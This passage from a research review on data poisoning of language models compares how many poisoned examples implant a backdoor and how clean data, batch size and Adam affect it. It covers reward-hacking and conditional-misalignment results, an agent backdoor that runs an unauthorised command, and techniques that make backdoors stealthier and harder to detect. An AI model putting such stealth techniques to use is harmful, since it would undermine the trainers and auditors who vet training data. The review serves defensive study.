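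The fall may be a real effect of dilution. At a batch size of 1, the full dataset puts an average of about 22,700 steps between one poisoned example and the next, so the model has a long time to drift away from what it learned. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs that passed 80% with 100,000 examples, also at a batch size of 1, the gap was only about 1,100 to 2,000 steps. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results therefore don't rule out dilution when poisoned examples are as sparse as they are here. Chance could also have contributed. CodeT5's ASR with the rule-based trigger fell to 10% at 250,000 examples but was apparently above 50% again at 300,000, and dilution can't explain a recovery. Training with several seeds at each size above 250,000 would show how much of the fall is real.

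### A threshold of 5% in preference data

Some older results seem to support the view that success depends on the share of poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make chat models helpful and harmless. In the first stage, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score responses the way these people would. In the second stage, the chat model writes responses to prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the chat model's weights to raise the scores. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons so that the harmful response was labeled as the better one whenever the prompt contained a trigger.

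The reward model was easy to poison. When trained on clean data, a reward model with 7 billion weights scored the harmless response higher in 73% of test pairs containing the trigger. With 212 poisoned comparisons, 0.5% of the data, this fell to 42.5%. The chat model was much harder to poison. At both 7 and 13 billion weights, its backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. One likely reason is that the poisoner can't supply the responses in the second stage, so the chat model has to produce a harmful response by itself before PPO can reinforce it.

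At a 3% poisoning rate, the backdoor failed after one epoch of PPO but appeared after two, though it was weaker than at 5%. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Two epochs at 3% do contain more exposures (about 2,550) than one epoch at 5% (about 2,130). But the reward model trained at 3% was less thoroughly poisoned. It preferred the harmless response in 38% of pairs with the trigger, compared with 28% at 5%. The chat model therefore got a weaker signal from each exposure, which could explain the weaker backdoor.

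Rando and Tramèr always used the same dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Their 5% threshold therefore also equals about 2,100 poisoned examples, and the experiment doesn't show whether the percentage or the number would apply to a dataset ten times as large. Other early studies that report only a percentage have the same problem.

### Counts in newer experiments

Three newer studies report a threshold in the number of poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) fine-tuned models to reply with the single word "Sure" when a harmful request contained a trigger word. Past about 50 poisoned examples, nearly every test request with the trigger got this reply. The threshold was roughly the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

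Lelle puts the reliable threshold for the LoRA backdoor at 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. Lelle also gives the first figure as a poison ratio of 4.2%, but all the runs used the same 546 clean examples, so the ratio only restates the count, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a larger dataset. The lower threshold in the larger model somewhat supports the idea that model size and dilution can offset each other.

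In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor added one unauthorised command when the date in the agent's instructions reached a certain year. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as formed if its ASR was at least 90%.

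In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half of the dataset was poisoned. Backdoors became common from about 1,000. They found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by poison fraction. Near the threshold, the seed made a large difference. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their data supports this only over a fourfold range of clean examples, compared with a hundredfold range in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

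Putting the thresholds side by side shows how much they differ:

| Experiment | Behaviour after the trigger | Training data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | one fixed sentence | 10,000 examples | 9 or fewer in most cases |
| Lelle | the "harmless" label | 546 clean examples | 23, or at most 15 in the larger model |
| Tan and colleagues | the word "Sure" | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | about 50 |
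| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | between 100 and 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | an extra command | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to 1,000 |
| Rando and Tramèr | compliance with harmful requests | about 42,500 comparisons | about 2,100 |

The number of poisoned examples needed may be nearly constant within one experiment, but across experiments it ranges from under ten to over two thousand, so the widely cited figure of 250 documents is not a general safety limit. Some of the spread comes from different definitions of success, and some from counting examples rather than exposures. Wang and colleagues trained for ten epochs, so their nine poisoned examples amount to 90 exposures, about as many as GPT-3.5-turbo needed in a single epoch to learn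 the German switch. The behaviour probably matters too, since the model has to learn more to add a correct command in the middle of a task than to output a fixed label. This is a guess, because no study in the table varied only the behaviour.

The rule that the number matters more than the share has at least one clear exception. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference through subtle differences spread over thousands of ordinary answers, and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

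### The share and false triggers

The share of poisoned examples also affects whether a backdoor stays hidden. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, a model could learn to run the unauthorised command without learning to run it only when the trigger was present. When at most half of the examples were poisoned, 31 of the 36 models with a backdoor ran the command on at most 2% of the inputs without the trigger. When more than half were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did. The others tended to run it on 10% or more of these inputs, which would make the backdoor easy to notice.

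A possible explanation from the toy model is that when most of the data is poisoned, the clean examples can no longer keep the base weight low, so the target output becomes likely even without the trigger. Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of this at lower fractions. CodeT5's false trigger rate stayed below 0.2% when less than 1% of the data was poisoned, and rose to as much as 1.2% at 10%.

A poisoner who wants the backdoor to stay hidden benefits from including some clean data. In some experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean examples strengthened the backdoor instead of diluting it.

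### Untargeted poisoning follows a power law

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much untargeted poisoning lowers a model's general quality. They pretrained language models in pairs, one on clean text and one on text in which a fraction ε of the tokens was corrupted. Both models in a pair had the same design, amount of text and training schedule. The damage Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

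Δ = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model − 1

Halder and colleagues found that it approximately follows a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^*a*

where C sets the overall size of the damage and *a* sets how quickly the damage shrinks as the share of poison falls. If *a* is 1, a tenfold cut in the share cuts the damage tenfold. If *a* is 2, the same cut reduces it a hundredfold, and if *a* is 1.3, about twentyfold. There is no threshold, so even a small share does some harm.

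Within each comparison the amount of text was the same, so the number of corrupted tokens rose along with their share. The runs alone can't prove that the share is what counts. The better argument is that, with plenty of data, the average loss during training is

(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poisoned loss

The average training loss depends on the share of poisoned examples but not on their number. Doubling both the clean and the poisoned text changes neither the average loss for any given weights nor the weights that minimize it.

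The simplest theory predicts that *a* should be exactly 2. Take a model with a single weight *w*. Let its clean loss be ½ × *h* × *w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0, and let the poisoned loss have a constant slope *g*. For small ε, the combined loss is lowest at about

*w* = −ε × *g* / *h*

The weight therefore moves in proportion to ε. Substituting this shift into the clean loss gives an increase of ½ × ε² × *g*² / *h*. The increase depends on ε² because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move away from that point raises it very little. Halder and colleagues prove a general version for any number of weights, if the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a proper minimum. In Seddik and Seddik's small model, the effect on clean accuracy also depends on ε².

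Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed during training. In a model with 774 million weights, both *a* and C changed steadily between checkpoints. At a comparable stage of training, both were higher in larger models.

Their explanation is that pretraining stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. A language model has many combinations of weights along which the loss is almost flat, and training along these takes a very long time. When training stops after a time T, the clean loss still slopes in some directions, so a small push from the poison has an effect proportional to ε rather than ε². With more training this slope shrinks, but the poison has more time to move the weights. In the version that Halder and colleagues apply to larger models, the two main contributions to the damage are

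ε × T^(γ − β) and ε² × T^(2γ)

Here β describes how fast the remaining clean error shrinks, and γ how fast the influence of the poison grows, with β larger than γ. Early in training the term with ε is larger, so *a* is close to 1. The two terms become equal when T is about ε^(−1/(β + γ)), and at that point both are proportional to

ε^(2β / (β + γ))

If β is twice γ, for example, the exponent is 4/3. The theory therefore predicts that *a* rises during training from 1 towards some value between 1 and 2. For smaller models, it predicts that *a* falls from 1 towards 0, because a mismatch between the training and test text dominates.

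This part of the theory is less certain than the power law. It assumes that the nearly flat directions have a particular heavy-tailed distribution, for which Halder and colleagues have some numerical evidence from one small model. It also assumes that real training runs last about as long as the two terms take to become equal. Halder and colleagues used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do, and they don't expect the law to hold for arbitrarily small ones. A value of *a* measured in a small or short run therefore can't be relied on to predict the damage in a large or long one.

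### Which quantity to estimate

For a backdoor with a distinctive trigger, it is more useful to estimate the number of poisoned examples than their share of the training data. If training lasts several epochs, the total number of times the model trains on poisoned examples is more useful still. A good first step is to estimate how many examples a single untrusted source could contribute. Wang and colleagues tested 20 poisoned examples because half of the code repositories in their dataset supply at least 20 examples each, so one compromised repository could easily supply that many.

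A trainer who only has an estimate of the share should convert it into a number for their dataset. If 0.01% of a source is poisoned, a sample of 10,000 examples contains about one poisoned example, and a sample of 10 million contains about 1,000. In most of the experiments above, the attack would fail with one poisoned example and succeed with 1,000. A small pilot run on a random sample of the data can therefore miss a backdoor that forms in the full run.

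The number and share of poisoned examples both matter when the number is close to the minimum. Extra clean data can then lower the ASR, as in the fitted Llama equation at 10 or 20 poisoned examples and probably in Wang and colleagues' full dataset. A trainer can't rely on this protection without knowing the minimum, which differs more than a hundredfold between experiments. Both quantities also matter in controlled experiments that need a precise backdoor, because the number largely determines whether the model learns the target output and the share affects how often the model produces that output without the trigger.

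The share of poisoned examples is the right measure of risk for untargeted damage, and more generally when clean examples contradict the poisoned ones on the same inputs. Adding clean data helps in those cases. A trainer worried about both untargeted damage and backdoors can't rely on a low percentage alone, because a share too small to affect the model's general quality may still contain enough examples for a backdoor.

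## How clean data can weaken or strengthen a trigger

Clean data had little effect on the backdoors for which Souly and colleagues found a nearly constant poison count. But it can also weaken or strengthen a backdoor, depending on what the clean examples have in common with the poisoned ones. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger can strengthen the backdoor, while normal responses to prompts that contain the trigger weaken it.

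### Lists of numbers that teach German

Clarke and colleagues used subliminal learning, in which one model, the teacher, passes on a trait through training data that doesn't visibly show it. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, which they instructed to answer only in German. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, the name that serves as the trigger. They kept a response only if it was a plain list of whole numbers, so the poisoned examples contain no German. For the clean examples, Qwen3-8B continued similar lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, the student, on these lists and asked it everyday questions.

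Clarke and colleagues found that a student model trained on only 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When they mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. In a similar experiment with Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%. Clarke and colleagues call the effect homeopathic learning because dilution seems to make the poison stronger.

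With 30,000 lists in total, the German rate was 0% when all were clean, rose to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all were poisoned. In a second set of runs on newly generated lists, the rate averaged 36.7% when 30% were poisoned and peaked when 35% were poisoned. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the height or position of the peak.

Longer training doesn't explain the 72%, since the control trained for the same number of steps on poisoned lists alone gave no German answers. Adding more poisoned lists didn't help much either. With 100,000 of them and no clean ones, at most 4% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael were in German, about the same rate as for names it had never seen in training.

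Gemma did learn the trigger from poison alone when there was enough of it. After training on 50,000 poisoned lists, it answered Michael in German 10% to 30% of the time, and after 200,000 it always did. Clean data is therefore necessary only within a range of poison counts. For Gemma, that range was from a few thousand to about 50,000. For Qwen3-8B, it was from about 500 to more than 100,000, since 400 poisoned lists had no effect even with 100,000 clean ones.

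### Bird names, digits and reward hacking

Three other experiments by Clarke and colleagues show the same pattern without subliminal learning. In one, the poisoned examples put the name Michael before a request for a bird species and answer with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training on such names can make a model write like someone from the 19th century on unrelated subjects. The clean examples use the names James or Alice instead and answer with bird names from the same book that are still current.

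Another experiment trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The clean examples were unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels. Every training set also included unpatched, correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Clarke and colleagues tested whether the patch would also make the classifier label a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, although no poisoned example showed one of these digits.

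The last experiment concerns reward hacking, or gaming the criterion that decides a score. In one poisoned example, the task promises a higher score for more jargon, so the answer defines a technical term with a string of it. Every poisoned example begins with an instruction that the only goal is to pass the grading script. Trainers add such instructions, a technique called inoculation prompting, so that a model links bad behaviour to the instruction and behaves normally without it. The clean examples are answers the model gave to similar tasks before this training, under an ordinary assistant prompt. After training, Clarke and colleagues asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice.

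| Experiment | Poisoned and clean examples | Rate with trigger, poison only | Rate with trigger, clean data included | Rate without trigger, clean data included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 and 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 600 and 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Digits classified as 7 | 500 and 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 194 and 776 (970 poisoned alone) | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

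The persona rates are too high in absolute terms because the judge model was lenient. The bird experiment also has a weaker control for training length. Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples for as many steps as they used for the mixture with 600 poisoned examples. The persona rate was 7.7%, compared with 77.3% for that mixture. Long training with plenty of clean data therefore isn't enough when there is little poison, but this control doesn't test what 600 poisoned examples alone would do in a longer run.

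The digit experiment is more convincing on this point, because every run had 1,500 steps. Adding clean digits therefore meant the network trained on each poisoned one fewer times, about 8 instead of 38. Yet the backdoor became six times as effective on the new digits. Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered its success rate to 6.2%, so extra data alone doesn't explain the rise.

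The networks trained with and without clean data both almost always classified the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when the patch was present. But the network trained without clean data also classified 83.5% of these digits as 7 when they had no patch. It had linked the target output to the shape of the digits as well as to the patch.

### Which clean examples strengthen the backdoor

The poisoned examples need a feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all number lists in nine settings, the German rate fell to 0% in every setting, including those where it had been above 90%. Without the name, both kinds of list are responses to the same sort of prompt, so the student has no cue for when to use German.

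The backdoor also depends on having some clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones. A mixture of 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists gave a German rate of 33.6%. Clarke and colleagues then replaced half of the clean lists with examples from Alpaca, a common dataset of general instructions. The rate fell to 28.4% with answers written by the original model and to 10.4% with the dataset's own answers. When they replaced all the clean lists, it fell to 0%.

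The bird experiment compared types of clean data more finely, using training sets of 5,000 examples, 4% of them poisoned. Qwen3-8B's persona rate was 77.5% when the clean data provided the closest contrast, modern names for the same birds that the archaic names refer to, matched using an error-free list. The rate was 39.8% when the clean data used current names for other birds from the old book. With general instructions as the clean data, at most one response in 200 showed the persona.

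General instructions sometimes strengthened the poison's effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, replacing the clean answers with Alpaca gave a misalignment rate of 9.7%, between the 6.7% for poison alone and the 15.7% for the original mixture. The poisoned tasks in that experiment are short requests for things like poems and definitions, which resemble Alpaca more than lists of numbers do. School mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no higher than poison alone.

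### Why the contrast matters

As in the earlier toy example, the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, and only the clean examples separate them. Without clean lists, a model tends to use the more prominent feature. That is probably the task, since the whole prompt and the format of the response express it, while the trigger name is only one word. A student that has linked German to number lists will still answer everyday questions in English.

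Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty that keeps its weights small. Let θ be the full strength of the trait in the poisoned examples, u the part that the model attributes to the task, and v the part it attributes to the trigger. Ignoring random noise, training minimises

n_p × (θ − u − v)² + q × n_c × u² + a × u² + c × v²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which have both features. The second is the error on the clean examples, which have the task but should show none of the trait. The last two are the penalty for moving away from the original model. The symbols are:

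- n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones.
- q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
- a is the penalty on the task, in units of examples. It has the same effect as adding a examples with the task and without the trait.
- c is the penalty on the trigger, in the same units. It is much larger than a, because a name is a small feature and needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

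At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

n_p × (θ − u − v) = (a + q × n_c) × u = c × v

Writing u and θ − u − v in terms of v and adding them up gives θ = v × (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)). The fraction L = v/θ of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is therefore

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which they didn't fit to data. With 5,000 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.3. For perfectly matching clean data (q = 1), the formula gives:

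| Clean examples | c/(a + q × n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

L measures the strength of the association, not how often the student answers in German. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 no matter how much is added. With only 100 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 15, and no amount of clean data can raise L above 0.06. The formula therefore reproduces both the failure of unrelated data to strengthen the association and the need for a minimum number of poisoned examples.

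Measurements inside two students also fit this explanation. Clarke and colleagues first recorded how the original model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, change when it is told to answer in German. In one late layer, the activations of a student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists had moved about 14% of the way towards German on prompts with Michael and 7% on prompts with other names, too little to change its answers. The activations of a student trained on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 clean ones had moved about 82% of the way for Michael and 4% for other names.

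The regression omits several factors that affect the result. It predicts that poison alone can never raise L above a/(a + c), or 0.03 here, but Gemma learned the trigger from 50,000 poisoned lists. It also predicts that more examples of both kinds always help, but in another experiment with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a misalignment rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave only 26%. For a fixed total number of examples, the formula puts the peak at a poison fraction of one half if q is 1. The German peak at 30% to 35% would require a q of about 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for prompts that differ in little more than the name.

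The model also has no optimizer and no batches. Clean data still dilutes the poison when the poison is very sparse. With 500 poisoned lists, the best German rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, Clarke and colleagues saw no such fall, even with 400,000 clean lists.

### Clean data that hides a behaviour

Some poisoned data changes a model's behaviour on its own, and adding contrasting clean examples can then confine that behaviour to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice without a trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%.

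They then added a trigger, an instruction to be malicious, to the same 1,500 examples and again added 30,000 general instructions without it. The rate was still low on prompts without the trigger, but it was 49% to 54% on prompts with it. This trigger is an open request for bad behaviour, which could explain some of the effect. But a made-up tag with no obvious meaning also worked, with a rate of 39% to 44% when there were 6,000 poisoned examples. The same clean data can therefore remove a behaviour or hide it, depending on whether the poisoned examples have a distinguishing feature.

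A feature of the prompt can become a trigger without anyone planting it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When an instruction asked the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and 22.3% with only 20%. The helpful chat hid the misalignment in ordinary tests, but even a large share of it reduced misalignment only slightly when the prompt resembled the code.

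The overall rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions, though, Dubiński and colleagues found that the rate peaked at intermediate shares, and they confirmed with extra seeds that the peak wasn't noise. This looks like the rise and fall in the number lists, but insecure code alone makes a model misaligned, so the behaviour there doesn't require clean data.

### Normal responses to the trigger

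Clean data weakens a backdoor much more directly when it includes normal responses to prompts with the trigger. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, using models they had trained with inoculation prompts. Their training examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French answers written entirely in capitals. The inoculation prompt asked for the unwanted trait and so acted as a trigger for it. The researchers replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the responses under this prompt with versions that lacked the unwanted trait, without changing the length of training.

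The unwanted trait became weaker under the inoculation prompt in all six combinations of model and trait. On average, it fell roughly in proportion to the share of responses that Dymkiewicz and colleagues had replaced, but the models still showed it substantially when half had been replaced. The share matters for the same reason as with contradictory answers to one question. In a write-up of an earlier version with five combinations, Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that the fall wasn't steady in every one.

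Trainers can use this method only if they know the trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues knew it because they had written the prompt. Ordinary clean data may happen to include normal responses to a common trigger word, but it hardly ever includes normal responses to a rare phrase.

Training a model to respond normally to phrases that resemble the trigger makes a backdoor more precise. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the inoculation prompt in the examples with the unwanted trait, and gave some clean examples a wrong password. The models then showed the trait much less with any wrong or altered password than with the correct one. Clean examples of this kind also make a backdoor harder to find by guessing, because similar phrases are less likely to activate it.

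### Testing a suspect source

A trainer who distrusts one source of data might fine-tune a test model on that source alone and look for unusual behaviour. A test model trained only on the 5,000 number lists would give no German answers, although a model trained on a mixture containing the same lists gives them 72% of the time. Reading the lists wouldn't help either, because they contain only numbers.

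It is safer to train on the suspect examples mixed with the data that will surround them in the real run, and to compare the result with a model trained on the same data without them. The test prompts also need to include features peculiar to the source, such as names, templates or standing instructions. Testing the German mixture with prompts that left out the name Michael would have found nothing. Training on the source alone is still a useful second test, because it can reveal behaviour that a mixture hides, as with insecure code.

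Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a data source before mixing it with others. They haven't tested this as a defence, but removing the names from their lists did eliminate the German answers. The approach depends on finding the relevant feature, which could be much less obvious than a name.

It isn't clear how often clean data strengthens a backdoor in practice. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, which they fine-tuned, mostly with LoRA, on poisoned data they constructed for the study. They didn't test pretraining. A mixed test also covers only the training stage it imitates, and later reinforcement learning on clean data can still strengthen a dormant backdoor by rewarding it, as Lai, Carlini and colleagues found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026).

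## Batch size and the order of the data

A larger batch gives each poisoned example less weight in its optimizer step, but it hardly changes how many steps contain poison, as long as the poison is sparse. If a trainer shuffles N examples, k of them poisoned, and splits them into batches of B, the expected number of poisoned updates per epoch is about

(N / B) × (1 − (1 − B / N)^*k*)

The second factor is roughly the chance that a batch contains at least one poisoned example. The formula is accurate when poison is sparse but gives slightly too few poisoned updates when it is common. The table therefore shows exact averages for 10,000 training examples, counting a smaller last batch as a step:

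| Batch size | Steps per epoch | Weight of one example in its step | Poisoned updates, 10 poisoned examples | Poisoned updates, 1,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 1/4 | 9.99 | 860 |
| 32 | 313 | 1/32 | 9.9 | 302 |
| 256 | 40 | 1/256 | 8.9 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 6.5 | 10 |

With 10 poisoned examples, two of them seldom land in the same batch of 32. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger batches weaken backdoors partly by reducing the number of updates that include poisoned examples. They point out that a batch size of 2 could leave as few as five such updates per epoch, but this happens only if the ten examples form five pairs, and the average at that batch size is above 9.99.

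The loss of weight is much larger. Under plain SGD, the trigger weight in the toy model of the German backdoor could rise by up to 10η per epoch at a batch size of 1, but only by 0.31η at 32. However, every clean example loses the same share of its influence, so on this arithmetic a larger batch doesn't favour clean data over poison. For small steps, SGD with a batch size of 32 behaves much like SGD with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate 32 times lower. Multiplying the learning rate by 32 roughly restores the effect of both clean and poisoned examples.

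### Adam and accumulated gradients

With AdamW and the closely related Adam, an example's influence doesn't shrink in proportion to the batch size. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, give the update rule. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g* and another, *s*, of its square:

*m* ← β₁ × *m* + (1 − β₁) × *g*

*s* ← β₂ × *s* + (1 − β₂) × *g*²

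new weight = old weight − η × *m* / (√*s* + ε)

Here *g* is the average gradient over the batch, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older gradients lose weight in the averages, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes 32 times smaller, so do *m* and √*s*, and the step stays almost the same.

In the toy model, only poisoned examples have a gradient on the trigger weight, so the first one moves that weight about as far in a batch of 32 as in a batch of 1. Later ones move it less because *s* still includes the contributions of earlier ones. With β₂ = 0.999, a common default, *s* decays by 63% in the 1,000 steps between poisoned examples at a batch size of 1, but by only 3% in the 32 or so steps between them at a batch size of 32. Once the averages settle, each exposure moves the trigger weight about 4.5 times less in the larger batch, rather than 32 times less.

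In a real model, clean examples also contribute to *s*. Averaging B unrelated gradients reduces their typical size by a factor of √B, but it reduces the poisoned example's contribution by a factor of B. The effect of each exposure therefore shrinks by a factor of about √B, or 5.7 for a batch of 32. This rough estimate suggests that dilution is much weaker under Adam than the figure of 1/32 implies.

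Comparisons between batch sizes also change how much data Adam remembers. At β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's contribution to *s* halves every 13.5 steps. That is about 14 examples at a batch size of 1 and 430 at 32. Marek and colleagues recommend holding this half-life constant in tokens, which means that going from a batch size of B to B* requires

new β₂ = old β₂^(B* / B)

For example, reducing the batch size from 32 to 1 raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9984. With this rule, small language models trained as well at the smallest batch sizes as at large ones. The best learning rate rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, whereas a common square-root rule would raise it 32-fold. Marek and colleagues didn't study poisoning, but experimenters can use their results to compare batch sizes fairly.

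The B in these formulas is the effective batch size, which may differ from the batch size in a configuration file. With gradient accumulation, the training program adds up the gradients of several small batches before taking one step, usually because a large batch doesn't fit in memory. A batch size of 4 with eight accumulation steps gives an effective batch size of 32, so each poisoned example has a weight of 1/32. Comparisons of poisoning experiments should therefore use the effective batch size. Souly and colleagues adjusted the number of accumulation steps to keep Pythia's original effective batch size of 1,024.

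### From batch size 1 to 32

Wang and colleagues varied the batch size from 1 to 32 for their three code models and three kinds of trigger, at poison fractions from 0.01% to 10%. At 0.1%, or ten poisoned examples, the average ASR fell from above 80% at a batch size of 1 to below 5% at 32. All nine combinations of model and trigger showed this trend. With five poisoned examples, CodeT5 learned the identical trigger only at a batch size of 1, where the ASR was above 30%. The false trigger rate didn't differ significantly between batch sizes.

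At a poison fraction of 0.1%, these models had about 100 poisoned updates over ten epochs at a batch size of 1 and about 99 at a batch size of 32, so a shortage of poisoned updates can't explain the fall. Dilution could, but Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, so the larger batches diluted the clean examples too. The larger batches also meant far fewer steps, and PLBART barely learned to summarise code at a batch size of 32.

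PLBART can't account for the whole fall, though. The overall average ASR at a batch size of 32 was below 5%, so CodeT5 and CodeT5+ averaged less than 7.5% even if PLBART's ASR was zero for all three triggers. These two models had mostly not learned the trigger, although they still summarised code fairly well, with BLEU-4 scores above 17, compared with about 19 after training on clean data at the default settings.

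This still doesn't show that large batches suppress triggers in particular. The models saw nearly 10,000 examples of summarising but only ten of the trigger, so training that changed the models less could lower the summarisation score by two points and almost eliminate the trigger's effect. A lower learning rate at a batch size of 1 might have had the same result.

A batch size of 32 doesn't always block backdoors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with that batch size and the same learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the equation they fitted to their results gives an ASR of about 84% for 40 poisoned examples among 10,000. Llama trained for one epoch, so it had 40 exposures to poisoned examples, compared with 100 in Wang and colleagues' runs. The models, target outputs and clean data all differ, and any of these could explain why Llama learned the backdoor more easily. Clarke and colleagues'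 German backdoor also formed in some runs with batch sizes of 128 and 256, and the ASR varied more between seeds than between the two sizes.

In an older experiment on images, batch size played only a small role. *Mithridates* (2023) searched for training settings that make a classifier harder to backdoor, using CIFAR10 photographs and a large patch as the trigger. The search covered batch sizes from 16 to 256 and varied many other settings at once. Batch size received an importance score of 0.05 for learning the trigger, the same as the learning rate and the choice of optimizer. These scores are averages over a wide range of settings, so batch size could still have a large effect at a particular learning rate.

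### What a matched run would have to show

To test whether large batches protect a model, an experimenter would need to train it well at batch sizes of both 1 and 32. They would tune the learning rate separately for each size on clean data, adjust β₂, and continue only if the BLEU-4 scores were close. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from a low value, should also take the same share of each run. Wang and colleagues' 200 warm-up steps were 0.2% of the run at a batch size of 1 and about 6% at 32.

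The experimenter would then add the same ten poisoned examples and train for ten epochs at both batch sizes. If the ASR at batch size 32 rose to around 80%, too little training probably caused the original fall. If it stayed near 5% while the summaries were as good as before, that would be much stronger evidence that averaging over a batch protects against sparse poison. The experimenter would need to run several seeds, because ten examples is close to the threshold for these models.

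The experimenter could also run the opposite test, keeping the batch size at 1 and lowering the learning rate until CodeT5's BLEU-4 score fell to 17. If the trigger disappeared there too, batch size would have no special role. Varying the number of poisoned examples would also be useful, since a batch size of 32 might only raise the number needed from nine to 20 or 30, and an attacker could easily add the extra examples.

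Without such a comparison, the practical advice conflicts. Wang and colleagues suggest larger batches as a simple precaution, while Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully used. Someone training on unvetted data has little reason to accept a worse-trained model to get a larger batch. But raising the learning rate to restore ordinary performance may remove much of the larger batch's protection.

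### When clean and poisoned data have separate batches

Batch size can have the opposite effect when clean and poisoned examples never appear in the same training step, as in horizontal federated learning. There, many participants, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages their changes. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and varied the batch size separately for honest and malicious clients.

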